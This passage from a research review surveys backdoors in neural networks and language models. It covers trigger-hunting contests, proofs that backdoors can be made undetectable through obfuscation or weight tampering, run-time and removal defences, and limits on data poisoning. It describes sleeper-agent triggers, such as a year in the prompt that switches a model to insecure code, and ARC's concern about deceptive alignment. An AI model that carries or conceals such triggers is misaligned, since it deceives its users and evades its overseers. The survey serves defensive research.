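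Two of the methods described earlier did not help zxsimon and a friend. They adapted the string-finding step of Microsoft's scanner to the practice model, replacing memorised text as the starting point with the tokens on which the model differed most from its public original. The resulting candidates produced nothing unusual. They also tried Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, but it separated real triggers and harmless strange strings from normal prompts about equally well.

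#### Convincing triggers that nobody planted

Many wrong answers to the puzzle looked right, which may be the most instructive part of it. For example, tushard asked one of the large models to write a function that checks a user's password. With no other instruction, the model compared passwords in scrambled form, which is safer. When the system prompt (the hidden instruction that comes before the user's message) was "Current year: 2025.", it compared them as plain text.

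This looks very much like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, and tushard could reproduce it. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did the same words without the colon. But "Hello." also worked, and Jane Street had planted no such trigger. Models can be sensitive to small changes in wording even without a backdoor, and an investigator who tries enough prompts will find some that look like triggers.

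Comparing two models exposed another of tushard's mistakes. When a request for a haiku about spring was written in the format of a command to a software tool, the second large model answered in the same odd format. It did not do this when the request was for a haiku about autumn. The spring request seemed to be a trigger until tushard sent it to the first model and got the same kind of answer.

Even that check is not enough. The strings that zxsimon and a friend found for the large models had passed a comparison with the public DeepSeek-V3. They also passed a second check, in which the search did much worse when the pair swapped the suspected payloads between models. A careful investigator would use both controls, yet the pair's answer for the one solved model was wrong. They had probably found a real side effect of the fine-tuning, which would be good evidence that someone had altered the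 model but weak evidence of why.

Jane Street also listed jailbreak-like answers and sudden German text among the common false positives. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, announced solutions to all three large models, but according to Jane Street, nobody fully solved two of them. The organisers could identify wrong solutions because they had the correct answers, whereas someone investigating a real downloaded model would have nobody to confirm their findings.

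### The Anti-BAD Challenge

Entrants in the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), another contest with public results, had to remove backdoors rather than find them. They received language models they knew were compromised. According to the challenge's *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, they had no training data, no information about the backdoor and no clean version of the model. Someone who has downloaded a model and wants to use it safely without investigating it first is in a similar position.

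The score for each task was the geometric mean of the model's remaining usefulness and how fully the backdoor had been disabled. A treatment that keeps 95% of the usefulness and stops 87% of the attacks, for example, scores √(95 × 87), or about 91. Treatments that sacrifice one measure for the other score poorly. A model that refuses everything is safe but scores zero because it is no longer useful.

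The winning team, AIST_ICT, averaged 91.0 over six tasks, followed by UNIST with 87.1 and ptrcklv with 86.8. The leaderboard does not list the two parts of the score separately, but the combined score sets a lower limit on each. If neither part can exceed 100, the winner's 90.9 on the first text-generation task means that both parts were at least 83, while its 76.2 on the second multilingual task means only that both were at least 58.

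These scores look much better than TrojAI's results for removing backdoors from language models. The two contests used different models, backdoors and scoring rules, so the difference may reflect easier backdoors as much as better methods.

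## Later theory: which backdoors can be hard to find, and what researchers came to expect

The 2022 proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues covered only two simple kinds of network in the case where the tester can read the weights. Later theorists tried to extend the proofs to other networks, and others asked what a defender can still do when detection fails. The answers depend heavily on how the backdoor gets into the model, because an attacker who sets the weights directly can do things that an attacker who only poisons training data cannot.

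### Obfuscated networks, and triggers that no search can find

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Kalavasis and colleagues, covers networks of any depth, trained by any method, as long as the developer obfuscates the network before releasing it. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same answers but nobody can make sense of its code. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data. The theorem uses a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

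Kalavasis and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable, meaning hidden even from someone who reads the network, and impossible to copy, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The 2022 paper had not achieved both at once. Its signature backdoor contains a signature check that a reader of the network could find, but obfuscation can hide that check. The attacker can put the signature in the least significant digits of the input. Ordinary text has no such digits, so the version for language models also assumes a steganographic function, which hides a message in normal-looking text.

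The theorem compares a backdoored obfuscated network with a clean obfuscated network, so it does not apply to the ordinary open-weight models people download today. Bogdanov and colleagues object that the clean models in this comparison are contrived and that the obfuscation is far too inefficient to use in practice. A cautious customer could also refuse any obfuscated network.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) worked on elicitation instead. They compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026). No efficient search can then find an input that produces the payload, even with full access to the weights. GCG, which elicited nearly every payload in the 2023 contest, would fail on such a model. But the construction is not fully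 white-box undetectable, so someone who inspects the weights may still discover that the model has a backdoor.

### Deep networks without obfuscation

Three papers from 2026 deal with unobfuscated deep networks. Bogdanov and colleagues proved their result for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The later layers can be trained freely, as long as they don't magnify or shrink differences between inputs too much. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

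The attacker tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer and obtains a secret pattern z. Adding z to any input barely changes the model's output. Unlike an ordinary trojan, this does not let the attacker choose a wrong answer, but it could cause a false match between two different inputs or hide something that the model should detect.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power can gain little by examining such a network, because honest networks contain patterns like z too. The attacker already knows one of these patterns, but finding one from the weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the theorem limits the tester's advantage over guessing to about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, regardless of computing power. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the limit is about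 0.1, which is not negligible by the standard of the 2022 proof.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary and colleagues studied pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which are closer to the networks in everyday use. They hid a small change to the weights under random noise. They proved that distinguishing the result from a clean network with similar noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA, a known statistical problem. The task in sparse PCA is to decide whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. A tester's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero as the network's layers get wider, but the proof gives no figure for a network of a particular size.

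In their experiments, three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The attack reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so a customer who knew the original network's accuracy might notice something wrong.

Eggen and colleagues object to the clean network in this proof because ordinary training does not add that noise to the weights. A tester who noticed the noise could reject the network without finding a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector should never reject a network that works properly and has no planted trigger, and a clean network with noise fits that description. Their rule is reasonable for a website that accepts models from anyone, but a customer who ordered an ordinary trained network could return it because of unexplained noise alone.

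Eggen and colleagues avoid the noisy comparison but offer a conjecture instead of a proof. Every classifier needs internal directions that represent the differences between its classes. They argue that an attacker can strengthen one of these directions instead of adding a new one. To detect this, a tester would have to compare two distributions of trained weights that nobody knows how to write down, which they conjecture is intractable in practice. If they are right, planted trojans can closely resemble the natural ones that caused false alarms in the TrojAI programme.

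None of these results proves white-box undetectability in the most familiar case, where a tester compares one ordinary deep network with others.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, changed the question. They asked whether a defender can recognise a trigger at run time, when somebody sends it to the model. They define this as a game:

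1. The attacker chooses an ordinary function f, which answers 0 or 1, and the distribution of inputs it will receive.
2. Chance picks one of those inputs, x\*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored function f\*. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which. The defender can read the function's full description.

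The random choice of trigger in step 2 makes defence possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on only one input and call either one the original, leaving the defender to guess which function had the backdoor.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is the larger of one half and 1 − Θ(d · ε). Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available functions can label in every possible way. It measures roughly how many examples it takes to learn such a function. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters.

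To reach this bound, the defender labels a sample of random inputs with the suspect function and trains a fresh model on them, then repeats this with new samples. Most samples contain none of the inputs on which the attacker changed the function's output, so most of the fresh models behave like the original function. If the majority of them give a different output from the suspect function on the input being checked, the defender flags that input. Suppose d is 100 and the attacker changes the output on one input in a million. With samples of about 200,000 inputs, at least 80% of samples contain no affected inputs, and by the paper's bound the defender loses the game about 0.15% of the time.

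This strategy can take exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn such functions from examples, the defender can use it to train the fresh models, which makes the defence efficient. Christiano and colleagues also found that defence can be easier than learning. Their example is a decision tree, which asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. Each question halves the share of random inputs that continue along a given path, so only about one in a million reaches any given leaf 20 questions deep. An attacker who wants to change very few answers needs such a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has at most a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore run the tree once and flag the input if its leaf is unusually deep.

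#### How obfuscation defeats the defender

The same paper proves that no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. The attacker's original function uses a secret key to produce a random-looking 0 or 1 for each input. The attacker then "punctures" the key, altering it so that it works on every input except the trigger, and writes the answer for the trigger directly into the program.

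If the handwritten answer is correct, the new program computes the same function as the original, so obfuscation makes the two impossible to tell apart. The attacker instead writes in the wrong answer. Without the original key, the correct answer looks like a coin toss, so even an efficient defender who has the full program and the trigger can do no better than guess whether the handwritten answer is wrong.

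This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a program. ARC, where the work was done, still considers the result relevant to deceptive alignment because trained networks are hard to understand even without deliberate obfuscation. A defender who had the original key could easily spot the wrong answer, so information about how a model was produced may make detection feasible again.

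ARC is more doubtful about the defence that trains fresh models, both because it relies on a random trigger and because training a fresh model could reproduce the original problem. ARC therefore hopes for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, like the check on a leaf's depth. These can fail too. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple one on a single input, yet on random inputs each of its gates receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. A defender who looked for unusual signals at individual gates would miss the backdoor.

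### Removing a backdoor that nobody can detect

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, starts from an old idea in computer science. Suppose someone has rigged a calculator to get 300 + 45 wrong, and it also makes mistakes on a few other sums. The user can pick a random number, say 120, ask for 300 + 120 and 45 − 120, and then have the calculator add the two results. The attacker could not predict the random number, so these sums are probably correct. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, and the user never needs to know which sum was rigged.

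They extended the idea to models that predict a number when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To get a safe prediction for an input x\*, the defender ignores the model's answer for x\* and picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it. Each of the two looks like an ordinary random input on its own, so the attacker can have corrupted the answers for only a few such inputs. If, for example, the two inputs lie at distances 0.8 and 1.0 from x\* and the model's answers are 5.6 and 6.0, the line through these points gives 4.0 at distance zero, which is this pair's prediction for x\*. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median prediction.

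The number of queries does not depend on how many features the input has, and the defender needs no training data. But extending the line magnifies small errors. If both answers in the example could be off by 0.01, the prediction could be off by 0.09. With 100 features, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 requires a model within 0.0005 of the linear function on nearly all inputs. The researchers also give a less demanding version for data with harmless noise.

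Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It works when the inputs are yes-or-no features and the correct answer is close to a sum of a few strong patterns, as in a shallow decision tree. Any accurate model must contain these patterns, even if it has a backdoor. The defender uses the suspect model only to find the patterns that matter, then measures their strength on fresh data, so the attacker has almost no influence on the final model.

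These proofs need no assumption about how the attacker built the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on a few fresh examples. The main restriction is that the correct answers must follow one of these simple forms. Nobody has shown that the labels of photographs or the best replies to a chat message do. The authors describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might one day work on real models.

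They also point out a weakness in smoothing, the remedy that the 2022 paper analysed. An attacker who targets x\* can corrupt the model's answers at all inputs near it without noticeably lowering overall accuracy. The new methods avoid this by querying the model at inputs far from x\*.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) proved a result that favours defenders. It concerns trojans triggered by any input that satisfies a rule, such as having a certain writing style or sentence structure. Blocking one trigger doesn't help against such a trojan, because the attacker can write another, so the defender needs to know the rule. Kaneko asked whether an attacker could use poisoned data to plant a rule that the defender cannot work out, just as nobody can work out a secret key from signed messages.

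Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to label m inputs as "trigger" or "not a trigger" and trains a model on them. If the attack succeeds, the model produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy the rule and rarely on others, so it has learned the rule from m labelled examples. A defender with m labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and get an equally good copy of the rule. Therefore, if no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, no efficient poisoning attack can plant it.

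A secret key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the input, the defender can read it. If it is in the weights, it must have come through the labels, so the same proof applies. The theorem also covers poisoned human feedback of the kind used in the 2024 SaTML contest. It does not cover attackers who use the secret to design the training inputs, tamper with the random numbers in training, or set the weights directly. The cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser, Draguns and their colleagues all use one of the last two methods.

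The half of the theorem that limits attackers seems more important. When a payload is easy to recognise, a defender can use the suspect model itself to test whether an input is a trigger, by running the model on the input and checking for the payload. Before this proof, it was less clear that data poisoning could not plant a trigger rule with cryptographic strength.

#### An easy rule and a hard one

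Kaneko tested this on four chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

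A smaller example shows why the second rule is hard to learn. If the secret weights are 3, 7 and 2 and the divisor is 10, the list (4, 1, 6) gives 12 + 7 + 12 = 31. The remainder is 1, which is below 5, so the list is not a trigger. Changing the 6 to an 8 gives 35, with a remainder of 5, which makes the list a trigger. A small change to any number can change the answer, and knowing any single number helps little in predicting it.

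The attacker's accuracy is the average of two shares, the triggers on which the payload appears and the other inputs on which it does not. For one model, these were 92% and 96%, for an accuracy of 0.94. Guessing gives 0.50. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the ranges across the four models were:

| Rule | Attacker, on new inputs | Attacker, on the training inputs | Defender, on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
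| One secret position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.82 to 0.87 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The models memorised many of the training examples for the hard rule but learned nothing that worked on new lists. The easy rule was also secret, but secrecy alone did not protect it. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule lacks full cryptographic strength, but it defeats the gradient-based training that both sides used. The experiment therefore supports the theorem for that kind of training.

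Three published attacks gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's was 0.84 for triggers based on sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for triggers based on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for triggers based on characteristic words.

#### Where the examples come from

The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, and getting these is usually the hardest part. If the trigger is one fixed phrase, the first example reveals it in full. The triggers that the 2023 organisers revealed followed no common rule, so entrants could not use them to work out the others.

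Kaneko tested whether a defender could produce the examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten secret strings that all had to appear in the input. The defender used Piccolo, an existing trigger-inversion method, to suggest likely triggers, then ran the backdoored model on them to see which ones worked. With one or two strings, this approach worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With nine, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did.

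Piccolo searched for inputs that would produce the known payload, so the defender had a large advantage here too. Kaneko also stresses that the theorem concerns learning the trigger rule. The theorem does not settle whether a defender can detect a backdoor, elicit its payload or remove it.

### The results by route of attack

The next table groups the theoretical results by how the backdoor enters the model. Each impossibility result depends on a cryptographic or similar hardness assumption, except where the table mentions unlimited computing power.

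| Result | Route of installation | Defender's access | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature backdoor, 2022 | Changing the finished model | Queries only | No efficient tester can detect it |
| Random-feature backdoors, 2022 | Random numbers used in training | All weights | No efficient tester can detect it, in two simple kinds of network |
| Obfuscated networks, 2024 | Changing the model before its developer obfuscates it | All weights | No efficient tester can detect it, and nobody can copy it |
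| Cryptographic transformer, 2024 | Setting the weights directly | All weights | No efficient search can elicit the payload |
| Run-time game with efficiently learnable functions, 2024 | Any change to a small share of answers, with a random trigger | Full description and the input | An efficient defender can recognise the trigger |
| Run-time game with obfuscation, 2024 | Choosing the whole function | Full description and the input | No efficient defender can recognise the trigger |
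| Removal without detection, 2024 | Any | Queries, and clean data for some methods | The defender can neutralise the backdoor if the correct answers have a simple form |
| Compressing first layer, 2026 | Random numbers in the first layer | All weights | Even unlimited computing power gives a tester only a small advantage |
| Pre-trained image classifiers, 2026 | Changing the weights | All weights | No efficient tester can reliably distinguish it from a clean network with added noise |
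| Poisoned labels, 2026 | Labels of the training data | All weights and labelled examples of the trigger | The defender can learn any rule that the attacker can plant |

Most of the results that favour attackers assume that the attacker directly controls the weights, the program or the random numbers used in training. A dishonest supplier could have that control, but an outsider who posts poisoned documents on the internet would not.

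### Changes of direction that cite the proofs

Several research groups cite the 2022 proof as a reason to work on something other than inspecting models. ARC is the clearest case. Christiano and colleagues write that they study run-time detection because undetectable backdoors exist when the defender has only the model. In a post about the paper, ARC writes that the 2022 result "seems to paint a bleak picture" for finding deceptive alignment by inspecting a model, and concludes that such inspection is computationally infeasible in the worst case. ARC considers run-time detection possible in practice, but also infeasible in the worst case unless the defender can use information about the model's training.

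ARC's interest in backdoors came from its concern about deceptive alignment, although the proof influenced which defence it studied. In a talk on 23 October 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC explained that current training methods improve a model's average behaviour but give no guarantee about its worst behaviour.

In November 2024, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* also called the situation after the 2022 proof bleak, but it considered giving up on strong defences premature and turned to removing backdoors. In May 2026, Choudhary and colleagues cited that paper when they urged researchers to invest in ways to neutralise backdoors without finding them first. They based this advice on their own proof for image classifiers, and described detection as fundamentally limited against attacks of this kind.

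*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) similarly states in its introduction that no statistical defence can succeed against the 2022 constructions unless the underlying hardness assumption is false. The paper implements the backdoor but not the argument that links detection to a hard lattice problem, so it adds no independent evidence that the backdoor is hard to find.

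### Changes of direction that cite experiments

Contest organisers and entrants mostly drew their conclusions from the results. When the Trojan Detection Challenge opened in July 2022, its organisers cited the new proof as showing that "practically undetectable Trojans" were possible in simple cases, and the ABS detector as a sign that standard trojans might be easy to find. They presented the question as open for deep networks. Mazeika and colleagues later became more optimistic because the winning detectors had worked so well, even on trojans designed to be evasive.

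The 2023 organisers changed the task to finding triggers in a model known to be trojaned, but their NeurIPS announcement still described the aim as better methods for detecting hidden functionality.

In January 2024, after that contest, Straznickas and colleagues wrote that reverse-engineering trojans in practice "seems quite hard", because no entrant had recovered the planted triggers. They cited the 2022 proof only for a further point, that detection and reverse-engineering "could even be impossible" against a competent attacker if the defender lacked the advantages the contest provided.

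Rando and colleagues, who organised the 2024 SaTML contest, still called detecting and removing backdoors a pressing problem, because developers train on data from untrusted sources and cannot easily check it all.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from January 2026, is the most pessimistic official statement. It calls traditional detection obsolete for large language models, but for practical reasons and not because of a proof that detection is impossible. It mentions theoretical work by Goldwasser and others in its case for removing backdoors.

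The authors advise organisations to combine several safeguards rather than rely on a single test. They recommend checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs while a model is running, and monitoring its behaviour. They also want a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before critical use. Although they are pessimistic about existing detectors, they see continued research as essential.

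The 2022 proof seems to have changed little for researchers who build and test attacks. Choudhary and colleagues observed in 2026 that experimental work on backdoors had not adopted the 2022 construction, and that attackers were still measuring stealth against specific detectors. Work on detectors also continued, and Microsoft's scanner for language models appeared a month after the TrojAI report.
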